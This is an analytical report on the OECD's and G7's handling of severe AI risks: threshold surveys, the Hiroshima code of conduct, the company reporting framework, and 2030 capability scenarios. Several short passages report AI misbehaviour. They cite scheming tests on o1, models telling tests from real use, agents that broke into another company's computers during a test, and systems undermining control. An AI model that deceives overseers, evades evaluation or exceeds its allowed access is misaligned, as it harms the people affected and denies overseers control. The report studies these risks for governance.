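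Of the respondents who gave their details, 31.0 percent lived in the United States, 16.4 percent in the United Kingdom and 13.8 percent in France. Academia, the public sector, the private sector and civil society each supplied between a fifth and just over a quarter of the respondents. The respondents covered a good range of sectors but were concentrated in three rich countries, which is less suitable for a subject that the OECD's partners in GPAI also have to deal with.

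The survey had 98 statements under 13 questions. Some questions covered the qualities thresholds should have, how to define and justify them, who should set them and how many there should be. Others covered the difficulties of using thresholds, who should check companies' systems and when, what should happen when a system exceeds a threshold, and how thresholds should change as AI improves. Respondents scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

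| Statement, shortened | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| If a model crosses a red line, the company should pause its development and deployment | 1.27 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
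| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes it hard to use risk thresholds | 1.23 |
| Regulators should not judge a system's risk unacceptable by training compute alone | 1.20 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Risk thresholds should not be part of a strict rule, because risk estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

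The experts wanted a limit on unacceptable risk and agreed almost as strongly that nobody could reliably estimate the risk. Asked in the survey whether this unreliability was a reason not to make the limit binding, they gave answers that averaged exactly zero. The worked example shows why, because under a strict rule, whether the company could release its model would have depended on whose guesses the government used, while a loose rule would have let the company go ahead either way.

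Experts were clearer about red lines. The average of 1.27 in favour of a pause is striking, because stopping development costs a company far more than filing a report. This rather strong agreement is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, in which Schuett and colleagues wrote that beyond disclosure the experts did not agree on what companies should do after exceeding a threshold. However, the experts had no definition of red lines that everyone accepted, and it's easier to support a pause before anyone has decided which model it would apply to.

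Respondents disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute, the statement with the widest spread of scores in the survey. Private-sector respondents were less willing than others to use compute even to pick out systems for examination. When asked whether there should be at least two levels of compute threshold, 13.7 percent answered "I don't know", the highest share for any statement. On whether thresholds should be expressed in numbers or numerical ranges, 32.2 percent neither agreed nor disagreed.

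The results probably overstate support for thresholds in general. Respondents were not asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that the questions might have implied they were. Someone who thought the whole approach was misguided could say so in a comment, but could still raise the averages by agreeing that any thresholds should be verifiable and justified. Some respondents questioned whether thresholds were appropriate, and four thought their views were too different to fit the survey's format.

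The wording caused other problems. The survey defined a "future-proof" threshold as one that governments regularly update, but some respondents may have taken the term to mean nearly the opposite, a threshold that survives changes in technology. The statement scored 1.47. Schuett and colleagues described their results as suggestive rather than authoritative, which seems right. Because the format encouraged agreement, the survey is better evidence of where respondents disagreed than of where they agreed.

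### The session in Paris

The OECD's AI unit and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, held a session on thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025. Participants came from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office, the industry's Frontier Model Forum, Humane Intelligence and SaferAI.

Participants discussed the difficulty of copying aviation's probabilities, but not all of them accepted that AI was too new for such numbers. Some pointed out that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to wait until the technology is more stable. It addresses the problem of general-purpose systems less well, because a reactor serves one purpose and its designers know what a disaster would look like.

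Participants noticed that AI companies had mostly chosen the same dangers for their thresholds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously. The OECD called this "an emerging consensus". There was also a warning against applying one standard of evidence to all of them, because cybercrime is an established problem while autonomy risks are newer. Requiring past cases for all of them would exclude loss of control, but a common standard loose enough to include it might also admit many speculative dangers.

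Others worried that if every company copied the same three categories, they could all miss risks outside them. Participants also stressed that "how safe is safe enough" is a question about values, and that a precise-looking probability can hide this. They wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to keep discussing the question together.

The session ended without a proposed number or a draft standard. The organisers listed open questions about how to measure risk, how to build consensus among experts and what should happen when a system crosses a threshold. They gave a British government e-mail address for anyone who wanted to help, so the United Kingdom was at least as ready as the OECD to continue the work.

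### Whether the OECD adopted a threshold

As of October 2026, the OECD does not appear to have included its own threshold in any publication or standard. The Recommendation has none, and the reporting framework grades events but does not require action at any grade. *Projects*, Choi's web page listing her OECD work, includes the consultation and the Paris session but no later project on thresholds. This is not conclusive, because the OECD publishes many AI papers and a colleague could have continued the work.

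The survey came out in August 2025, ten months after the last response, as a white paper on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Three of its six authors worked for the OECD, but it is not part of the OECD's AI paper series, and there is no record that a government committee approved it. It therefore ranks below a working paper in the OECD's order of authority, although its subject came from the co-chairs of an OECD expert group, which heard early results in November 2024.

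The OECD had good technical reasons to hold back. The experts it consulted disagreed about the role of computing power and about whether exceeding a risk threshold should stop a release, and they had little faith in risk estimates. If the OECD had published a number, countries could have written it into their laws, as they did with its definition of an AI system, before anyone knew whether it was right.

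The approval process may have mattered just as much. The incident definitions let each country decide what "serious" meant, so a government could accept them without committing itself to much. A threshold would be useful only if it limited that freedom. Any GPAI member that disliked a threshold could block a report recommending it, and a report loose enough for every member to accept might have contained little more than a statement that very dangerous systems need extra care.

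## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD's reporting framework

The Group of Seven (G7) gave the OECD a way to work on severe AI risks without first getting 38 governments to agree on the wording. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. All seven countries belong to the OECD, but the other 31 OECD members have no say over a G7 text. In October 2023, the G7 issued a code of conduct for AI developers that covers nuclear and biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The OECD then ran developers' reporting on how they follow the code. Its questionnaire, opened to the public in February 2025, mentioned neither these weapons nor self-copying models in its questions.

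### The 2023 survey of G7 governments

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. They wanted an early review of the opportunities and risks of generative AI, so the OECD sent G7 members a questionnaire and drafted a report on their answers in July and August. The report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), presents the results as a snapshot of the first half of 2023.

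The governments worried mainly about familiar risks. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Canada's Privacy Commissioner ranked their concerns as disinformation, copyright, privacy, and then bias and discrimination. A ministerial statement on 7 September listed transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and, last, "security and safety" (G7, 2023).

Neither list includes loss of control or catastrophic harm. "Security and safety" could cover both, and its position on the ministers' list may not mean much, since they did not call the list a ranking. The questionnaire was also about generative AI, which naturally makes officials think of fake news and copied pictures. Still, the answers came from the governments themselves, so they are better evidence of official priorities than the scores that the Expert Group on AI Futures began collecting from its own members that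 August.

The ministers also outlined ten principles for AI developers. The first was that developers should take "appropriate safety measures" and consider societal risks before releasing a system. None of the ten mentioned weapons or self-replication. The G7 (2023) leaders welcomed the finished texts on 30 October. By then, the first principle had grown to more than a page on testing and included a list of severe risks.

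The list therefore went well beyond the priorities that governments had given the OECD a few months earlier. The code does not name the government that proposed it. The leaders approved the code two days before the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit, and officials preparing for the summit were probably thinking about the same dangers. G7 digital ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

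### Severe risks in the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has eleven "actions". The first calls on developers to test their systems throughout the lifecycle, using both their own staff and independent outside testers. During testing, developers should "devote attention" to seven kinds of risk. Two are about bias, privacy, disinformation and human rights. The table below covers the other five and adds a row for loss of control.

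| Subject | What the code asks developers to consider |
|---|---|
| Weapons | Whether AI makes it easier, including for non-state groups, to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Offensive cyber capability | Whether a system can help people find and exploit weaknesses in software, though the same ability may be useful for defence |
| Health and safety | The effects of systems interacting and using tools, including their capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure |
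| Self-replication | Models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |
| Chain reactions | One event whose effects could reach "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" |
| Loss of human control or oversight | Nothing |

Self-replication is the entry closest to loss of control, though the code does not give a reason for including it. The same line also covers training other models, which developers often do on purpose, for instance when they use a large model to produce examples for training a smaller one. A company could therefore treat the whole line as ordinary quality control.

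The code does not mention people losing control of an AI system, and it contains no provision for developers to keep a means of stopping one. Its action on security addresses theft of models by outsiders or disloyal employees. The same measures might help prevent a model from escaping on its own, but developers would not have to test them for that purpose.

The code names several catastrophic dangers but lacks the override clause found in the 2024 AI Principles, which name none. A developer who followed both texts would cover more of the problem than one who followed either alone.

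The G7's strongest statement, which comes before the eleven actions, is that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It called doing so "not acceptable". Read literally, this would rule out releasing a model that was likely to cause mass casualties. But the code does not define "substantial", and because it is voluntary, each developer decides which risks qualify. The commitment to consider severe risks applies only "as appropriate", the same qualifier that governments later put in the override clause.

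The G7 promised to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms", in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others, to help hold organisations to the code. The G7 has no permanent secretariat, and the OECD already had staff working on AI.

### From the pilot to the public questionnaire

Italy chaired the G7 in 2024 and made the use of the code one of its priorities. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied it. People from companies, universities and civil society contributed to a draft form, which a G7 working group oversaw. Twenty organisations from ten countries then tested the form between July and September, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), which the British government published. This account mentions neither the OECD Council nor GPAI's Plenary, so the form probably did not need the consent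 of every OECD or GPAI member.

The pilot form, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), reprinted the first action in full, including its list of severe risks. A question on how each organisation identified "the risks referenced in Action 1" referred respondents back to that list. A developer could still give a poor answer about weapons or self-replication, but OECD staff could easily have noticed by checking the answer against the list. Other questions covered the points at which developers ran their tests, what they measured, and the limitations of those measurements.

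The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, a questionnaire launched the following year, has 39 questions under seven headings. The first question asks how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Others cover testing before a system leaves development, and work with outsiders on "systemic risks". No question mentions weapons, offensive cyber capability, self-replication or loss of control, though the first heading cites Action 1 by number, so respondents could look up the list there. The questions also don't cover thresholds, which 16 companies had promised in Seoul to set.

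The OECD most likely removed the list to make the form shorter and less repetitive. The pilot form printed the same long extract three times, before the questions on identifying, evaluating and managing risks, and the plan after the pilot was to shorten the text and avoid duplicating other frameworks. There is no sign that a government or a company asked the OECD to remove the list. But the change left each company to decide which severe risks to discuss, and readers of its report could no longer see which ones it had left out.

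The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. Participants could appear under an official HAIP brand. But Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) warned that the brand would not be an endorsement of a company's practices or a certification that it followed the code. It also warned that no binding law backed the code or the form.

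### The reports of 2025

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, and 25 had reported by the end of the year. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. Their review is more critical than the OECD's own, although one of them, Karen Kornbluh, is a former US ambassador to the OECD.

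Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon took part, while Meta and xAI did not. Developers based in China could not take part, because the framework is open only to organisations from OECD or GPAI countries and places that adhere to the AI Principles. A Korean preparatory school submitted a 14-page report, compared with ten pages for Anthropic's and 60 for Microsoft's, according to the annex by Bogen and colleagues.

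The reports were hard to compare because they came from such a mixed group of organisations. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some answered as developers and others as users of systems that another company had built. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services firm, marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI.

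*How are AI developers managing risks?*, a September 2025 OECD working paper by Perset and Fialho Esposito, analysed 20 of the reports. In its press release, the OECD (2025) said leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Its examples included adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and AI tools that help people understand a model's behaviour.

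The evidence for that announcement was the companies' own description of their work, which shows only that they say they are taking such steps. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) highlighted the same analysis's findings that the reports varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure, and that companies often mentioned EU law as an influence on how they governed AI. If EU law did influence them, the voluntary reports may partly have recorded the effects of binding rules.

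Bogen and colleagues found most answers, even the more detailed ones, "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in use from those they were planning or trying out. They described programmes for testing dangerous behaviour but rarely gave error rates or other results. This was partly because of the form, since many questions were about whether an organisation did something, not exactly what it did. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave the least detail and relied on documents they had already published.

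### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported about control

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) deals with control more directly than the questions required. It lists "system oversight and control" as a type of risk and explains this as "inadequate human-in-the-loop processes or unclear escalation paths", meaning that staff have not organised their supervision properly. This wording, which a bank could also use about its trading software, describes a failure by people and would not obviously cover a system that resisted supervision.

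Other answers deal more directly with loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it evaluated "model autonomy risks" along with chemical, biological and cybersecurity ones. For its o1 model, it cited tests by two independent organisations. Apollo tested for scheming, in which a system pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people overseeing it. METR tested how well the model could act on its own and carry out AI research. OpenAI's answer did not give the results, but linked to the model's system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model.

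OpenAI also described a threshold, although the form had not asked for one. Under its internal rules, a model that scores "High" on capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. OpenAI did not explain in its answer what a model would have to do on its own to reach either level.

Anthropic gave even less detail on the form itself. When asked about its methods and metrics for evaluating risk, the company directed readers to sections of its website. Anthropic submitted the report in April 2025 and updated the linked page on 23 July 2026, so the link no longer leads to the original text. Readers would need an archived copy to see what the company was telling the OECD about loss of control when it submitted the report.

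Anthropic had a reasonable motive for answering this way. Its page explains that the voluntary frameworks overlap considerably, and one set of answers is easier to keep accurate than several. But Bogen and colleagues warned that such links make it difficult to compare companies or follow one company over time. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports differ greatly in how much they disclose on the form, but this difference is not evidence of which company was better at keeping its models under control.

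### Version 2.0 and AI agents

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new version distinguishes between companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them, and companies that only use AI systems, so that each can concentrate on the relevant questions. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, and the OECD added questions on agentic AI.

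By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. Fewer than half of them were on the OECD's public list by 30 November 2026, although other organisations had reported without pledging. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere had submitted reports under the new version, but Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI had not, although both had pledged to report.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a staff blog post from 23 November 2026, counts 31 reports between June and September. Nine came from French organisations, up from none in 2025. France chaired the G7 in 2026, and Japan, where HAIP began, had supplied the most reports in 2025. Who reports therefore seems to depend a good deal on encouragement from national governments. Such encouragement is useful for recruiting participants, but it may not reach the developers of the most dangerous systems.

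Twenty-six of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a second staff post from 1 December. Some have a few agents for internal research, and others include agents in many products. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying risks from agents, and 16 described how they covered agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime.

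Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to. This is probably the most important of the figures for loss of control. An agent that can only search the web may run on the same model as one that can also make payments. Testing the model alone would give the same result for both, but the second agent could empty a bank account if it disregarded its instructions. One very small firm wrote that it checks what each AI tool "could do without human action", so even a company without a large safety department can consider this question.

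The other six organisations with agents did not report specific practices for identifying the risks. Some may have no such practices, while others may have them but did not report them. Even with tick-boxes, readers cannot tell from the form which is the case.

The questionnaire nevertheless comes closer to addressing loss of control than its first version did, because it now covers AI agents. In March 2025, members of the Expert Group on AI Futures had already discussed agents that disregard instructions.

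### What unverified answers can establish

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* presents voluntary reporting as a way to make companies more transparent, let them learn from one another, and bring AI development closer to democratic values. Participants at an event summarised in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* added that voluntary frameworks can complement national policies because they allow "faster learning cycles". The framework's history supports their point about speed. The OECD replaced the first version in less than 16 months, whereas the Council took five years to revise the AI Principles.

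The reporting framework is also meant to increase the use of AI. The OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, told IT-Online that sharing practices on security and accountability "will contribute to the adoption of AI". Governments had a similar hope for the AI Principles in 2019.

Bogen and colleagues describe how preparing a report can also help a company find gaps in its policies and settle who is responsible for what. This could reduce risk even if nobody outside the company read the report. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, who had several audiences in mind, including international bodies and policymakers. Some participants objected when the interviewers proposed scoring or ranking the reports. Without a comparison, customers cannot easily reward the more careful developer, so companies have less commercial reason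 to be careful.

A published report puts a company's claims on record. If the company later behaves differently, journalists, customers and former employees can quote the report against it. Governments can also learn from a collection of reports which practices companies are willing to claim. This could help them write binding rules, because a company can hardly argue that a safeguard is impractical after announcing that it already uses it.

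The reports are not proof that a practice exists or that it works. According to its disclaimer, the OECD does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before it publishes them. The first version of the form required organisations to confirm that their answers were truthful to the best of their knowledge, but this was only their own assurance. Twenty of the 26 reporting companies with agents said they look for the risks, but the share may be lower among other companies, because those that volunteer to report are likely to be more careful.

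Two developers could both report that they test their agents for disobedience when one gives outside experts a month with an unreleased model and the other runs an automated test overnight. Both would count among the 20. An auditor could discover the difference by asking for records of the tests. If both tests missed the same behaviour, the companies would have reported honestly but been wrong about their systems, and an auditor would find that much harder to discover.

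Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies disclose which parts of a report outsiders had audited, who the auditors were, when they did the work and what they found. Readers could then give more weight to those parts, and the OECD would not have to inspect anyone. This would address false or exaggerated claims, but not tests that were too weak. As of 30 November 2026, the OECD was still publishing submissions without checking them. It plans to use those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

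## The 2026 paper on where AI could be by 2030

On 3 February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper on what AI systems might be able to do by then. One of its scenarios extends to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the most capable people at most or all tasks. The paper does not discuss people losing control of such a system.

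### Four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues built their scenarios from published research, interviews with nine experts and extrapolated trends, using evidence available up to October 2025. Each scenario describes the most advanced systems of 2030.

- Progress stalls: The best systems closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do tasks that would take a person hours, but they still make things up and need detailed prompting and review. The historical comparison is with passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960.
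- Progress slows: Systems complete well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. People define the tasks and review important decisions.
- Progress continues: Systems carry out many professional tasks that might take a person a month, provided the work is entirely digital. People set the general direction and the limits.
- Progress accelerates: Systems match or surpass people in most or all cognitive abilities. They work towards broad goals, which they can revise themselves if circumstances change. Robots still mostly lag behind people.

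The paper also has eight variants, in which some abilities are ahead of or behind the others. Two extend the last scenario, and Hobbs and colleagues called both speculative. In the first, robots catch up and AI matches or exceeds people in every ability the OECD measures, which is one definition of AGI. In the second, progress continues past that point to superintelligence.

Which scenario comes true depends partly on whether more computing power keeps producing more capable models. Hobbs and colleagues cited an estimate that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for OpenAI's GPT-4, and that electricity supply would probably start to limit further growth at that point. Another uncertainty is whether training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, improves a system's reasoning about other subjects.

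The fastest scenario also relies on AI helping to build better AI, and the evidence for this was mixed. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with coding assistants completed 26 percent more tasks. In a different trial, such tools slowed experienced developers by about 20 percent, although the developers believed they were working faster.

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the scenarios because they thought the uncertainty was too great. They did report that the interviewees' expectations for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, and that all the interviewees considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. This gives governments a rough idea of expert opinion, but "plausible" could mean a one-in-three chance or a one-in-a-thousand chance, which would justify very different budgets.

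Despite the paper's disclaimer, its summary credits the scenarios to "the OECD" rather than to the six named authors, so a journalist could easily report them as an official OECD forecast.

### The capability scale

Hobbs and colleagues compared the scenarios using the AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD published in a trial version in June 2025. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed the indicators to compare AI with people in nine abilities. Each ability is rated on five levels, with level 5 roughly equal to human performance. The scores for 2030 in the table are hypothetical.

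| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | AGI variant | Superintelligence variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
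| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In the "progress continues" scenario, problem solving and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own reasoning, each rise by two levels. Present systems often go off track during long tasks and fail to notice. At level 4, a system working on a month-long software project could recognise that its design was failing and try another. Social interaction reaches only level 3, so the system could deal coherently with the project's various clients but would be less reliable with them than with the code. Physical manipulation also reaches level 3, so a company could give the system the whole software project but would probably still need people to install the machines that ran it.

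The starting scores describe AI in late 2024, but the paper uses them as the baseline for changes "from 2025". The baseline therefore leaves out most of a year in which, according to the paper, AI systems reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The scale also ends at human level, so the superintelligence variant can only be marked ">5", whether a system is slightly or vastly better than people.

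### From scores to task lengths

Hobbs and colleagues made the scenarios more concrete with research by METR, which measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert, and looks for the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. For software engineering, the starting figure was 137 minutes, and it had been doubling about every seven months. (The text gives 217 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, but this is probably a slip, since 137 minutes is two hours and 17 minutes.)

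If progress continues at the same rate, eight doublings take 56 months:

137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or about 24 days

This is the paper's figure for mid-2030. If progress stalls, the length of the tasks systems can complete doubles only once more, to about four and a half hours. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before, and systems can complete tasks that take about two days.

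The accelerating scenario assumes that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. This has a strange mathematical consequence, because the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed 70 months:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

Taken literally, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in under six years. Hobbs and colleagues avoided this by stopping at one month, beyond which they thought task length was no longer a useful measure. They called the 10 percent figure, which nobody has measured, "relatively arbitrary". The date of their fastest scenario depends heavily on it. With 30 percent, the scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3 percent in 2034.

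The paper counts a "month" in these projections as 43,830 minutes, a calendar month including nights and weekends. Someone working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to work that long. If the benchmarks measure working time, as they appear to, the "progress continues" scenario projects a larger advance than its summary suggests. However, a company cannot leave a system unsupervised if it succeeds only half the time. For an 80 percent success rate, the tasks would have to be five to ten times shorter.

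### Less supervision, but no discussion of control

The paper describes what AI could do and does not assess the risks. It does not discuss misalignment, catastrophic harm or the failure of human oversight, though it mentions "controlled environments" such as laboratories, quality control and people's control over their personal data. Its one use of "racing" refers to governments and societies trying to keep up with AI, not to developers cutting corners to beat each other.

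The scenarios still imply a large change in human control. If progress slows, people review a system's important decisions. If it continues, they only set directions and limits, and if it accelerates, the system can revise its own strategic goals. Hobbs and colleagues presented these changes as gains in autonomy, but they also reduce supervision. If a system took a dangerous shortcut on the third day of a month-long project, the people using it might not find out until the end.

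Experts interviewed for the paper pointed out that how closely people work with AI is a design choice as well as a technical matter. This is useful for governments because they can regulate design choices. A company might have a system that can work alone for a month and still require it to stop for approval every day. The paper does not discuss when governments should require such approval.

Capability scores alone cannot determine how dangerous a system is, an objection some members of the Expert Group on AI Futures had already raised. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes a system's ability to undermine human control from its propensity to do so, meaning how often and why it uses that ability.

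The same document proposes watching for early signs such as systems copying themselves, resisting shutdown or improving the software that surrounds them. None of the OECD's nine indicators is designed to measure these. The closest they come to measuring a system's values is "ethics", one of six aspects of robotic intelligence. The scenarios are still relevant to loss of control, because a system that cannot plan for more than an hour is unlikely to escape its operators for long, but they leave out much of what a government would need to know.

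### The International AI Safety Report

The other half appears in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments requested at the UK's 2023 summit and that the OECD helped with but did not write. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), also came out in February 2026 and uses the OECD's four scenarios in its chapter on what AI can do. On its page for the trajectories paper, the OECD wrote that the work by Hobbs and colleagues had "contributed empirical foresight to the safety assessment".

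The report's writing team also helped Hobbs and colleagues, who thanked it for discussions and comments. The OECD had a nominee on the report's advisory panel, as did more than 30 countries and other international organisations.

The two documents differ most in how they treat loss of control. Bengio and colleagues gave it an eight-page section and defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". They judged that current systems could not do this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go undetected before release. This is a problem for the OECD's indicators as well as for capability thresholds.

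This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "loss of control". If a company loses control of an AI agent for an afternoon and then shuts it down, that is a serious failure, but it falls outside the definition because the company had a way to regain control. The Singapore document uses almost the same definition and adds that people might give up control passively as well as lose it to a system that works against them. The OECD's accelerating scenario could lead to either, because people would have reasons to stop checking a system that does nearly all professional work better than they do.

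Different approval procedures probably help explain why the content differs. The Safety Report's writers had full discretion over the text, and the panel of government nominees gave only technical feedback. A government that disliked the section on loss of control could argue against it but could not block it. The OECD could therefore contribute to an international assessment of loss of control without asking its members to approve any text on the subject.

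The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, but Hobbs and colleagues made a single, very general one, that policymakers should consider the full range of possible trajectories.

### Who contributed, and why risk was left out

The acknowledgements in the trajectories paper show that Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report, and Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the OECD's own expert group. Both have long warned about loss of control. Russell and five of the seven other interviewees were senior advisers to the Safety Report. When the Safety Report uses the OECD's scenarios, it is therefore partly drawing on its own contributors' opinions, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it looks.

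The paper lists eight interview questions, all about what AI might be able to do, how certain the experts were and how much human involvement systems would need. None was about whether people could keep control of those systems. Russell and Bengio, who were among the experts interviewed, may have raised the issue anyway, but the published summary of the interviews does not include it.

The authors thanked nine delegations, including the United Kingdom's, and the interviewees included Jonas Sandbrink of the UK's AI Security Institute. The authors also thanked five people as members of the Safety Report's writing team. Two of them, Patrick King and Hannah Merchant, are listed in that report as institute staff working for its secretariat. The British government clearly had an interest in the project, but these links do not show that it changed any particular sentence.

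The other delegations thanked were those of Brazil, Greece, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Spain and Türkiye. The United States, Japan, Germany and France are not on the list. Their delegates may have had no comments, or may have commented without being named, since the authors also thanked GPAI delegates in general, so their absence does not show that they ignored or opposed the paper. The governments that were thanked did not necessarily agree with it.

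Leaving risk out probably made the paper easier for governments to accept, though there is no direct evidence that this was the reason. An official who thinks AGI is hype can point to the scenario in which progress stalls, and one who expects AGI soon can point to the last scenario. Neither has to accept that AI is dangerous or that anyone should regulate it. A claim that superintelligence might escape human control would immediately raise the question of what governments should do about it, and they disagree much more about that.

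This matters less for a working paper, which needs no government's approval, than for later reports. The Secretariat could reuse the scenarios in a report that governments approve without reopening the argument about loss of control. There are also more ordinary explanations for the choice. The expert group had agreed to begin with technical capabilities, and a second long account of loss of control would have duplicated the Safety Report.

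### Progress since October 2025

Some of the paper's evidence soon became outdated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated GPT-5's task length at 214 minutes using a revised set of tests. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

From the revised figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, AI would take about 15 months to reach 16 hours in the OECD's "progress continues" scenario and about 14 in the accelerating one. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5's release. On this measure, AI had moved faster than in any of the four scenarios. However, METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and the tests mainly cover software work.

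AI also improved quickly at mathematics. Hobbs and colleagues had described "steady progress" on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, from 2 percent solved in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected version of the hardest tier in September 2026. These figures come from different sets of problems and do not form a single trend, but the later result far exceeds the "some university level mathematics" in the scenario where progress stalls.

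The scenario in which the systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 is therefore already out of date for software and mathematics. Progress could still plateau later, and Hobbs and colleagues allowed for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a halt. These results also provide little evidence about robots, which the experts expected to improve more slowly.

Evidence about control is harder to update. The Singapore document, from August 2026, repeats the conclusion that AI systems cannot yet cause a loss of control, but it cites the Safety Report, whose evidence predates December 2025. The conclusion therefore does not cover the systems of summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test. The document adds that systems have used their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios.

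### Later papers in the series

The trajectories paper was number 55 in the OECD's Artificial Intelligence Papers series. By May 2026, the economics index RePEc listed two more, one on agentic AI and one on trade. The OECD also lists papers in the series dated 26 May, 16 September and 7 October 2026. It describes the October paper as a report on a conference in Madrid about AI in healthcare, so that paper is unlikely to discuss superintelligence.

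No title in RePEc's list of the series mentions loss of control, misalignment, races between developers or catastrophe. This is weak evidence about what the papers cover, since the November 2024 report discussed misalignment and races but its title mentioned neither. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, number 56, is the most likely of the later papers to deal with control, because agents act with less supervision than chatbots. Its title doesn't show whether the paper treats this autonomy as a danger or, like the trajectories paper, mainly as an ability.

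## Objections from member governments and business groups

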